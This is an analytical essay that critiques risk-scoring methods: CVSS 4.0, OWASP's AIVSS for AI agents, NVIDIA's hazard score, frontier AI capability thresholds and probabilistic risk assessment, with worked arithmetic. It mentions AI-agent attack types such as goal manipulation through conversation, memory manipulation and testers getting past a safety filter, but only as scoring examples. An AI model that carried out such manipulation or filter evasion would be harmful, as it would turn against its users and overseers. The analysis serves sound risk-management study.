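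The complaint about risk is harder to address. Version 4.0 has separate labels for scores that include threats or local conditions, but someone has to supply that information. In SC Magazine's *CVSS 4.0 keys-in on threat intelligence metrics and OT, ICS and IoT*, a manager at the security company Qualys predicts that organisations without the staff to supply it will use their suppliers' scores.

### AIVSS and its formula

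OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds some of this missing context for AI agents, systems that pursue goals and act through external tools. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The idea is reasonable because a flaw that exposes a database does more damage in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

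An assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and rates the agent 0 (none), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full) on each of ten factors. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant through conversation.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
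| Language | Prompts in ordinary language directly drive tools and planning | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its environment drive autonomous decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies greatly in behaviour, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Acts for reasons that nobody can trace | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 |
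| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
| Self-modification | Alters its own tools or control flow, or runs code it has written | 1 |

The factors add up to 6.5. The formula is

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is the case. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assistant's flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. With OWASP's default values of 0.97 and 1,

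uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1

AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, so the flaw moves from Low to High.

### What the arithmetic does to the scores

OWASP warns users that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they shouldn't average them and should treat findings in the same band as equivalent. But the formula itself averages ten ordinal ratings, subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the results, and advice about reading the output can't correct the errors this introduces. The NIST defence of CVSS 3.1 excluded using CVSS scores this way, and version 4.0's scores are even less suited to it because they largely reflect positions in a ranking.

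The value of 0.5 for a partial rating, for example, implies that two partial capabilities are as dangerous as one full one. Suppose two agents each have a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0. One agent has full ratings on five factors and none on the rest, and the other has partial ratings on all ten. Both flaws score 7.4. Changing the value of a partial rating can produce a relabelling reversal, because the second flaw would score 6.9 and drop to Medium if the value were 0.4, but would score 7.9 and rank first if it were 0.6.

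The formula also compresses the range of scores. Before mitigation, it can be rewritten as

AIVSS = *k* × 10 + (1 − *k*) × CVSS

where *k* is the sum of the factors divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. The result is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum score of 10. For the assistant, *k* is 0.63, so a five-point difference between two flaws with the same factor ratings shrinks to 1.8 points. A flaw with no impact at all would still score 6.3. In an agent whose factors add up to 9, every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more becomes Critical under the default values. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores in all four bands, but seven of them end up Critical and the other three High. By OWASP's own advice, users should treat those seven as equivalent.

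Mitigation has the opposite effect. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the total and can push it below that floor. In one worked example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 gets an AIVSS score of 9.9. Strong safeguards would reduce it to 6.6. No finding with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, so none can be rated High or Critical, even if the agent controls a city's water supply.

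### Overlapping factors

Several factors partly measure the same thing. A full rating for language requires prompts that drive tools, and a full rating for context requires autonomous decisions, so giving an agent powerful tools and the freedom to use them can raise its ratings on four factors instead of two. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, four full ratings add 1.9 points and two add 1.0.

The CVSS score may already include some of the danger that the tools and multi-agent factors measure. OWASP tells assessors to rate damage to other systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and its links with other agents. The two factors then count that reach again. This is double counting through correlated factors, as when the same interruption is counted against two pumping stations.

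Adding the factors also misses how they interact. An agent with powerful tools may be fairly safe if a person approves every action, and so may an autonomous agent that can only read public web pages. An agent with both autonomy and powerful tools is much more dangerous, but the formula adds the same amount for the second factor as for the first.

All ten of OWASP's examples get a full point for opacity, so that factor does almost nothing to distinguish them. Other ratings are open to dispute. The assistant gets 0 for tools but 1 for language, although full marks for language require prompts that drive tools. It also gets 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goals, but under the scoring guide, an agent that can change only its prompts or configuration gets 0.5. An assessor who gave 0.5 for both language and self-modification would score the finding 6.3 (Medium) instead of 7.1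 (High).

Part of the difficulty is that scores in the scoring guide depend on what the agent can do, while scores in the worked examples often depend on what matters to the particular flaw. In an example about a compromised software library, OWASP gives language a 0, regardless of the agent's interface, because ordinary language plays no role in the attack. Two assessors could follow the same document and rate the same agent differently.

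### Whether anyone has validated the weights

All ten factors have equal weight, so the ability to act without approval counts the same as long-term memory. OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, a "provisional anchor" that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work. OWASP offers a December 2025 survey of contributors as an "external validation signal" for the whole system. The respondents ranked the ten types of risk that the worked examples illustrate.

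| Risk | CVSS | AIVSS | Contributors' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Access control | 8.7 | 9.7 | Highest |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | Low |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 | Close to highest |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
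| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | Close to highest |

The contributors placed goal manipulation near the top, but its example has the lowest AIVSS score. Each score describes one invented case, while the contributors judged whole types of risk, so comparing the two can neither validate nor refute the formula.

OWASP also notes that the contributors' average ratings for the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range, and takes this as support for a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach". But averages also bunch together when respondents disagree, and a narrow spread doesn't show whether the ten factors deserve equal weight.

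The NIST study suggests a better test, in which experts who had not helped design AIVSS would compare pairs of specific findings, each with a full description of the flaw and the agent. Researchers could then measure how far the scores depart from the experts' ranking. This would show whether the formula reflects expert opinion, which is the most anyone has shown for CVSS 3.1. Testing whether the scores predict harm would require records of what happened to agents after scoring.

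### Decision trees

In 2019, Spring, Manion and their colleagues proposed an alternative to CVSS called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It replaces the formula with a decision tree. An analyst chooses from ordered answers to a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how much harm it could do to the organisation's work. Each path through the tree ends in an action, from waiting to fixing the flaw immediately. Different users, such as software suppliers and the organisations that install their software, can have different trees.

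The invented branch below shows how a tree could handle autonomy and tools for a flaw that attackers have demonstrated but not yet exploited.

| Who approves actions? | Agent can only read data | Agent can change critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each one | Fix at the next update | Fix at the next update |
| The agent acts alone | Fix at the next update | Fix immediately |

Neither capability is urgent alone, but the combination is. A sum in which each capability adds the same amount can produce this result only if the cut-off for urgent action lies above the score for one capability and below the score for both. The tree contains this rule explicitly. Like the car industry's Action Priority table, it can't have a relabelling reversal, and a manager who disagrees with a decision can see which branch to change.

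Like that table, the tree also relies on its designers' judgement and is subject to range compression. The number of paths is another limit, because it grows quickly as questions are added. Ten questions with three answers each, as in AIVSS, would produce 59,049 paths, so the designers of a tree have to decide which few questions matter most. Designers using an addition formula can avoid that decision by including every question.

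OWASP is working on an SSVC method for AI agents and intends people to use it with AIVSS. Its decision tree would turn severity bands into decisions about what to fix. But if an AIVSS band is one of the tree's inputs, the decision will still depend on the value assigned to a partial rating and on the overlap between factors. A tree that used autonomy, tools and possible damage directly as inputs would avoid both problems.

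## NVIDIA's 1-to-64 hazard score for AI models

The American chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models, rates anything that might go wrong with a model, including harms such as disinformation that need no software flaw, whereas AIVSS rates flaws that someone has already found in an AI agent. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's method. This edition, which applies from August 2025, appears to be the latest. NVIDIA has since released Model Risk Bench, a set of shared risk definitions, tests and further training for AI models, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) does not indicate that Model Risk Bench replaces the score.

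NVIDIA's assessment has two stages. The first sorts models into five categories, which determine how much scrutiny each model gets. The second scores each of a model's hazards from 1 to 64. NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, by which it meant general-purpose models more capable than any in existence, but that the same method would apply if it did.

### Five categories of model

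An assessor looks up a model's intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy in a table, which NVIDIA says is not exhaustive.

| Category | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, translation | Only responds to requests |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent |
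| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| MR5 | – | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no approval |

The highest of the three ratings determines the model's category. A model that detects objects on shop shelves is MR1, and one that detects surgical instruments is MR3 because of its use in healthcare. Engineers only have to document their test results for MR1 and MR2 models. For MR3 models, they also document the safeguards and review them periodically. An MR4 model needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit, and an MR5 model needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

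Ordinary safeguards don't lower the category. A self-driving vehicle's vision system stays at MR3 even if it never makes a mistake. But NVIDIA allows a lower category if engineers test a model under well-defined conditions and then restrict it to those conditions by technical means.

### Five ratings and one score

In the detailed assessment, a team lists a model's hazards with the help of a company repository, which draws on public databases of AI incidents. It then scores each hazard with this formula:

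risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

NVIDIA calls the first bracket severity and the second observability, so the score closely resembles the risk priority number.

| Rating | Levels and numbers |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
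| Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localized 0.5 |

The levels are ordinal. NVIDIA doesn't say what percentage counts as a high probability or how long a transient hazard lasts. The 324 possible combinations of ratings produce only 36 different scores, and 18 of the combinations score more than 32, half the maximum.

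### Two hazards that change places

Hazards A and B are invented examples. In hazard A, a customer-service model often quotes the wrong price for one product, and nobody notices until a customer complains. In hazard B, a coding assistant very occasionally erases a customer's database without warning.

| Rating | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability, 4 | Very low probability, 1 |
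| Duration + speed of onset | Transient 0.5 + rapid 1 = 1.5 | Permanent 2 + instantaneous 2 = 4 |
| Detectability + predictability | Latent 2 + localized 0.5 = 2.5 | Latent 2 + random 2 = 4 |
| Score | 4 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 15 | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 |

Hazard B ranks first by one point. If NVIDIA numbered the frequency levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, hazard A would score 8 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 30 and hazard B would still score 16, so hazard A would rank first (a relabelling reversal).

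The new numbers are no more unusual than the old ones, since NVIDIA's other four scales already double at each step and only frequency rises by one. Numbering frequency 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 would make it double too and keep the maximum score at 64. Hazard A would then score higher, 15 to 8.

Neither numbering shows which hazard is worse. If a high probability meant 50% a year and a very low one meant 0.1%, hazard A would be 500 times as likely as hazard B, not four or eight times. To compare the hazards, a manager would also need to know how much a wrong price and a lost database would each cost.

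The dominance rule, which identifies the comparisons that hold under any numbering, covers 12,636 of the 52,326 pairs of combinations, or about a quarter, compared with a third for the risk priority number.

### What the severity term leaves out

The severity bracket omits the number of people harmed and the size of the loss. If a photo app's model erases one holiday picture, the loss is permanent and instantaneous, so its severity is 2 + 2 = 4, the maximum. If another model helps a terrorist group develop a pathogen that kills 100,000 people over several months, the deaths are permanent but the harm builds up gradually, so its severity is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. An assessor who called the onset rapid would score it 3, still below the 4 for the holiday picture.

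If the two hazards had the same frequency and observability, the lost picture would score 1.6 times as high as the epidemic. Even if losing the picture were 1,000 times as likely as the epidemic, the epidemic would have a far larger expected loss on any sensible valuation of a life.

The word "localized" belongs to the predictability scale, where the alternatives are "uniform" and "random", so it doesn't describe how widespread the harm is.

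Duration and speed are still worth recording. Harm that lasts longer usually does more damage, and harm that starts suddenly leaves less time to intervene. NVIDIA's suggested remedies address both. Human approval of important decisions slows a hazard down, and returning to an earlier version of a model can end it sooner. But the total loss depends on the loss per day multiplied by the number of days, so an hour's failure across a hospital network can do more harm than a year of bad music recommendations.

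The omission matters most for the hazards that NVIDIA associates with frontier models: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and "at-scale discrimination". A biased hiring model can get the same rating whether it wrongly rejects ten applicants or ten million, even though the hazard's name refers to scale.

The formula also omits control, although Simkin and colleagues define the third part of risk as the ability to control or detect a hazard. It counts only detection and prediction. They acknowledge that engineers have fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model. If misuse of such a model were easy to detect and localized, it would get the lowest observability score, 1, even if nobody could stop it.

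Like the National Risk Register, the score represents each hazard by a single point. A disinformation entry has to use one frequency and one duration for both a few false posts and a campaign that changes an election result.

### A sample score of 49

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that can spread disinformation. Its hazard score starts at 49, and three controls reduce it to 5. A filter that blocks toxic prompts makes the hazard less likely, a limit on requests slows its onset, and a hidden watermark makes the model's output easier to detect.

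The formula can't produce the score of 49 in NVIDIA's example, though NVIDIA doesn't acknowledge this. Under the published table, each bracket can equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. Multiplying the two brackets by a frequency from 1 to 4 gives 64, 48 and 40 as the three highest scores. The 49 may be a misprint for 48, or a placeholder, since NVIDIA labels the example a template.

If the model started at 48 and each control changed only the rating that NVIDIA lists for it, there are two ways to reach a score of exactly 5, and this is one of them.

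| Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability, 4 | Very low probability, 1 |
| Duration | Permanent, 2 | Permanent, 2 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous, 2 | Gradual, 0.5 |
| Detectability | Latent, 2 | Hard to detect, 1 |
| Predictability | Uniform, 1 | Uniform, 1 |
| Score | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 | 1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5 |

Both ways require the prompt filter to make disinformation drop from the highest frequency level to the lowest. That is a strong claim for one filter, and a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell that the result depends on this drop.

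The fall from 48 to 5, about 90%, doesn't show that the controls prevent 90% of the harm, because the percentage depends on how the levels are numbered. If frequency were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, the same controls would cut the score by 95%, from 96 to 5. If each level stood for a frequency ten times the one below, with numbers from 1 to 1,000, the score would fall by more than 99.9%, from 12,000 to 5. The only conclusion that holds under every numbering is that the risk is lower after the controls, because three ratings fall and none rises.

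Adding the ratings inside each bracket also distorts the score. Suppose a watermark makes a latent hazard easily detectable. If the hazard is random, observability falls from 4 to 2.5, which lowers the score by 37.5%. If the hazard is localized, observability falls from 2.5 to 1, which lowers the score by 60%. The score falls by a larger percentage in the second case, though the watermark makes the same difference to detection in both.

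The ratings for detectability and duration also overlap, because a hazard that nobody notices tends to last longer. Suppose a hiring model has a gradual, hidden bias with a low frequency and a uniform pattern. If the bias is permanent, its score is 2 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 1) = 15. Monitoring makes the bias easy to detect, which reduces the score to 7.5. But early detection would also let the company correct the model sooner, and an assessor who therefore changed the duration from permanent to transient would get 3. The same monitoring lowers the score by 50% or 80%, depending on whether the assessor also changes the duration rating.

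A measured reduction would be easier to interpret. If 20 in 100 test prompts produced disinformation before the filter and two did afterwards, the rate on those prompts would have fallen by 90%, regardless of how the levels were labelled. According to Infosecurity Magazine, NVIDIA intends Model Risk Bench to measure the effects of such safeguards. Such tests could replace a guess about frequency with a count, but they can't show how much harm each piece of disinformation does.

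### NVIDIA's case for relative levels

NVIDIA presents the score as a way to compare risks, not as an exact measurement. Simkin and colleagues argue that people perceive risk differently, so "the exact quantity of each individual risk does not provide much insight", and that it is far more valuable to know the relative level of perceived risk across models and types of harm. Engineers often have to accept more of one risk to reduce another, and a common score is meant to help them weigh these trade-offs.

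AI teams need a common way to rate hazards. A safeguard that protects privacy may make a model less accurate for some users, and specialists in each problem tend to use measures that the others can't interpret. A shared list of ratings at least makes every team consider how quickly a hazard develops and whether anyone would notice it.

Even if the scores are used only to rank hazards, not as exact quantities, the order of hazards A and B depends on whether the frequency levels are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 8. If every team uses NVIDIA's numbers, their rankings will be consistent with one another, but they will all depend on the same arbitrary choice.

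Trade-offs place even stricter requirements on the numbers, because engineers have to compare the sizes of two changes. Suppose a team can implement only one of two remedies. A price check would lower hazard A's frequency from high to medium, and a delay before deletion would change hazard B's onset from instantaneous to rapid.

| Remedy | Reduction with frequency numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 | Reduction with frequency numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 |
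|---|---|---|
| Price check for hazard A | 15 − 11.25 = 3.75 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| Deletion delay for hazard B | 16 − 12 = 4 | 16 − 12 = 4 |

The delay is slightly better under NVIDIA's numbering, while the price check is almost four times as good under the other.

If the score is meant to reflect perceived risk, NVIDIA could compare it with the judgements of engineers, customers and people affected by the models, much as the NIST study did for CVSS. Simkin and colleagues report no such test. Good agreement would support only the order of the scores, as with CVSS.

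### Why the first stage is safer

This problem doesn't affect how NVIDIA sorts models into MR1 to MR5, because the highest of three ratings sets the category, and finding the highest requires only their order. If NVIDIA numbered the categories 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, or used letters, every model would stay in the same category and need the same approval.

Taking the maximum still requires a row to mean the same level of scrutiny in all three columns. NVIDIA puts healthcare and non-deterministic agents in the same row, which means it judges that they need the same scrutiny. Someone could reasonably disagree, but readers can see the judgement in the table, and a critic can argue for moving healthcare up a row without recalculating anything.

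The rule also ignores combinations of factors, so a molecule-discovery model used in healthcare as a non-deterministic agent is only MR3, the same as a healthcare model with MR1 capabilities and autonomy. A shop's object detector that acts without approval is MR5, the same as any future frontier model. This is range compression, though here it leads to too much scrutiny. NVIDIA concedes that its simplified categories have reliability problems but considers them a better guide to risk than the computing power used in training.

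### Marks from outside assessors

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. NVIDIA's framework got 16% overall, just below the median of 18%, and 11% for risk analysis and evaluation. Five of the grades are directly relevant to the hazard score.

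| Criterion | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes models of how each risk could cause harm | 25% | The ratings give some structure but don't trace the steps that lead to harm |
| Defines its method for modelling risks | 0% | It is unclear how assessors arrive at the ratings |
| Gives priority to severe and probable risks | 50% | It combines likelihood, severity and observability but publishes no scores for particular scenarios |
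| States how much risk is acceptable | 10% | It sets no maximum for the score after controls |
| Shows that its controls keep risk acceptable | 25% | It doesn't explain the fall from 49 to 5 or why 5 is acceptable |

These complaints are mostly about missing evidence. Stelling and colleagues don't object to multiplying ordinal ratings, and they call the scoring framework "sophisticated" and "quantitative". They also commend NVIDIA for breaking severity down into parts, but don't mention that neither part measures the size of the harm. They gave NVIDIA 50% for setting priorities, the joint second-highest mark. The highest, 75%, went to Cohere, which describes the likelihood and severity of harms in words, from low to very high.

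The study's summary of NVIDIA is inconsistent. It lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among the company's strengths and a lack of risk modelling among its weaknesses, while the study's detailed marking gives that methodology zero. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that marking involves judgement, and that a company may do more internally than it publishes. For example, NVIDIA's engineers may have guidance that defines "high probability", but outsiders can't check it.

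Stelling and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could easily set a limit on the score that remains after controls. Which hazards passed would depend on how the levels are numbered, just as the ranking does. A limit of 15 would reject hazard B, which scores 16, but if frequency ran from 0.5 to 4, hazard B would score 8 and pass. They acknowledge that a limit on the score would be "somewhat abstract" and would prefer NVIDIA to state the acceptable probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. Renumbering the levels would not affect that limit, and applying it would require estimating how much harm a hazard could do.

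## Frontier AI risk assessment: levels, matrices and probability models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, rarely state the kind of limit that Stelling and colleagues want from NVIDIA, such as an acceptable probability of a given number of deaths. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from the University of Oxford, that the companies rely on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. Developers test models for that capability and respond when a model reaches the threshold. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the response may be to withhold the model or stop developing it. In the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, the thresholds are arranged in levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards.

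### Capability levels

The ladder below is invented and covers cyber attacks only.

| Level | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known methods of attack | Monitor use |
| 2 | Help a skilled person break into a small firm's network | Filter requests and check who the users are |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended network without help | Withhold the model from the public |

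Like NVIDIA's five model categories, the ladder needs only the order of its levels, so renumbering them would not change any model's safeguards.

The ladder leaves out likelihood. A level 2 model stays at level 2 whether the developer offers it to 20 vetted researchers or to 20 million anonymous users. The level also describes danger before safeguards. Suppose a level 2 model would have a 1% chance a year of contributing to a serious attack if its developer only monitored it, and a level 3 model would have a 5% chance. If the level 3 safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, the level 3 model's chance falls to 0.5%, half that of the level 2 model with monitoring alone.

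It still makes sense to start from capability, because a developer can test what a model does before releasing it but can't control the number of attackers or their plans. As Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a successful test proves that a model has a capability, but a failed one may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. A model that tests at level 2 may therefore belong at level 3.

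A safety margin could allow for this, but a margin is hard to define when levels are only ordered. To be cautious, the developer can apply the level 3 safeguards to level 2 models, but it can't say how much protection this adds because the distance between levels isn't defined. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out safety margins.

### How much risk the companies accept

Developers also have to decide at which level each safeguard should begin. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer should first set a limit on the risk it accepts, then explain why the safeguards required at each threshold keep the risk below that limit. All 12 companies in their study scored below 25% for defining the risk they would accept. The companies' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions.

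The median mark for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would get 39% in this area, compared with 75% for governance. One explanation from Stelling and colleagues is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of analysing frontier AI risks are still being developed.

These percentages are also semi-quantitative scores, since the researchers weighted and combined their marks. They observed that a company with every leading practice would score 54% overall, triple the median, but that result depends on the weights and on the value given to a partial mark. The finding about acceptable risk is less sensitive to these choices because every company did badly.

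Vague limits also make the frameworks hard to enforce. In California, large developers must publish their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate one. A regulator has almost nothing to check in a promise to keep risk "acceptable", but could check whether a company had kept the estimated yearly probability of a thousand deaths below one in 100,000.

### What the EU code accepts as an estimate

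The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Ziosi and her colleagues report that the chapter requires risk estimates expressed as "a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the chapter. The estimates may be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative. What a reader can do with an estimate depends greatly on its format.

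| Format | Example in the code | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" or "critical" | Put risks in order |
| Qualitative matrix | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" | Put two risks in order unless one is more likely and the other more severe |
| Quantitative matrix | A range of percentages and a range of losses in euros | Calculate limits for the expected loss |
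| Probability distribution | None | Calculate the expected loss and the chance of an extreme one |

Suppose a company reports a 1% to 5% chance of losing €100 million to €1 billion. The expected loss from that outcome lies between €1 million (1% of €100 million) and €50 million (5% of €1 billion). If another company reports a "moderate" risk, nobody can tell whether it is larger or smaller than the first company's. A score like NVIDIA's also appears to be an acceptable format.

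Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination and human rights violations are difficult to express as clear estimates of any kind, and that loss of control over an AI system has no relevant historical record. A rule requiring euros and percentages for every risk might produce invented figures or lead companies to neglect whatever they couldn't quantify. The case for omitting numbers is weaker for ransomware, where investigators have years of cases. A company that has used such records to estimate a loss discards information if it reports only "moderate".

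The code does ask for safety margins, which must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. A company with a quantitative estimate could meet this requirement by, for example, treating the probability as three times its best estimate.

### One risk through the probabilistic method

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI so that different assessors can produce comparable estimates. Nuclear engineers use the method to calculate how a series of failures could damage a reactor core. For AI, assessors work through a list of a model's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they write scenarios, break them into steps and estimate the probability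 of each step given the earlier ones. Multiplying conditional probabilities in this way also corrects the formula for terrorism risk.

For example, suppose an AI model might help criminals shut down the computers of several hospitals. The figures are invented and cover one year.

probability = P(the model is capable of it) × P(criminals use it, given that it is capable) × P(20 to 700 people die, given that they use it)

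probability = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002

Evidence can inform the estimates for individual steps. For example, if testers got past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessors would adjust their estimate according to how closely the test resembled a real attack.

The likelihood levels run from 0 to 8, and each level from 1 to 8 spans a factor of ten. A probability of 0.002, or 0.2%, is at level 6, which covers 0.1% to 1%. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The hospital attack is at severity level 2. A table then converts the likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

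| Likelihood level (lowest probability) | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 (1 in 100) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 (1 in 1,000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 (1 in 100,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 (1 in 1 million) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 (1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
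| 1 (1 in 100 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The hospital attack gets risk level 4, but errors in the steps compound. If each of the three probabilities could be three times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 1 in 13,500 to 5.4%, and the risk level anywhere from 2 to 5.

Assessors may record several outcomes of one scenario. Suppose the attack also has a 3% chance of killing about five people and a 0.02% chance of killing about 2,000. Both outcomes get risk level 4 as well. If the middle outcome would kill about 100 people, the three outcomes have expected losses of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.4 deaths, for a total of 0.75. A team that recorded only the middle outcome would report the same risk level but miss nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths.

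### How different two level 4 risks can be

Seven cells of the table contain a 4. If each severity band ends where the next begins, they cover the following expected losses.

| Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 1 to 20 | 0.1 to 20 |
| 1% to 10% | 1 to 20 | 0.01 to 2 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 20 to 700 | 0.02 to 7 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 700 to 40,000 | 0.07 to 40 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 to 3.5 million | 0.4 to 350 |
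| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 to 3.5 million | 0.04 to 35 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3.5 million to 500 million | 0.035 to 50 |

Two risks at level 4 can therefore differ by a factor of 35,000, from 0.01 expected deaths to 350. The table can also give the higher level to the risk with fewer expected deaths. A 1.1% chance of 20 deaths (0.22 expected deaths) gets level 5, while a 1-in-11,000 chance of 3.3 million deaths (300 expected deaths) gets level 4. Aversion to catastrophe can't justify this order, because the lower-rated risk would also kill more people if it happened.

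The spacing of the severity levels is part of the cause. Wisakanto and colleagues set the limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55 and so on) and rounding the results. They chose this accelerating sequence because harm from AI could spread through society and grow. Each severity level therefore starts at 20 to 143 times as many deaths as the one below, while each likelihood level is only ten times as likely as the one below. Yet across much of the table, one step on either axis raises the risk level by one. Unlike the evenly spaced logarithmic bands in Britain's risk register, these levels don't combine into a consistent measure of expected loss.

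The likelihood scale also has a gap between level 1, which stops at one in 100 million, and level 0, which starts at one in a trillion. If two assessors agree that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people, one could round the likelihood up to level 1 and get a risk level of 6, while the other could round it down to level 0 and get a risk level of 0.

The summary that decision-makers see shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios and the highest overall for the whole model. Relabelling can't affect a maximum, but a maximum doesn't show how many risks there are. Ten independent scenarios like the hospital attack, each with a 0.2% chance, have about a 2% chance of producing at least one such disaster. A single entry with that probability would be level 5, but the summary still shows level 4. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall in each cell, so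 a careful reader can find them.

Under this method, assessors who disagree compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that any of them can justify. This guards against complacency, but a team of ten will tend to report higher levels than a team of two for the same model. Anyone comparing two models would need to know who assessed each.

The method is implemented in a spreadsheet that was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Its scenario descriptions and written reasons may prove more useful than its risk levels. A developer who has estimated a probability and a number of deaths could simply publish both.

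### Carrying ranges through a chain of causes

Researchers at SaferAI, the organisation behind the study of company frameworks, keep their estimates numerical throughout. Ziosi and colleagues summarise the method of Malcolm Murray and his co-authors, which other work has applied to nine models of cyber risk. Murray's team chooses representative scenarios, breaks each into a series of events, and gives each event a measurable quantity, or parameter. They estimate what would happen without AI, then use test results to judge how AI changes each parameter. Statistical tools combine the estimates into an overall risk. Because no test measures real attacks directly, such work typically relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities.

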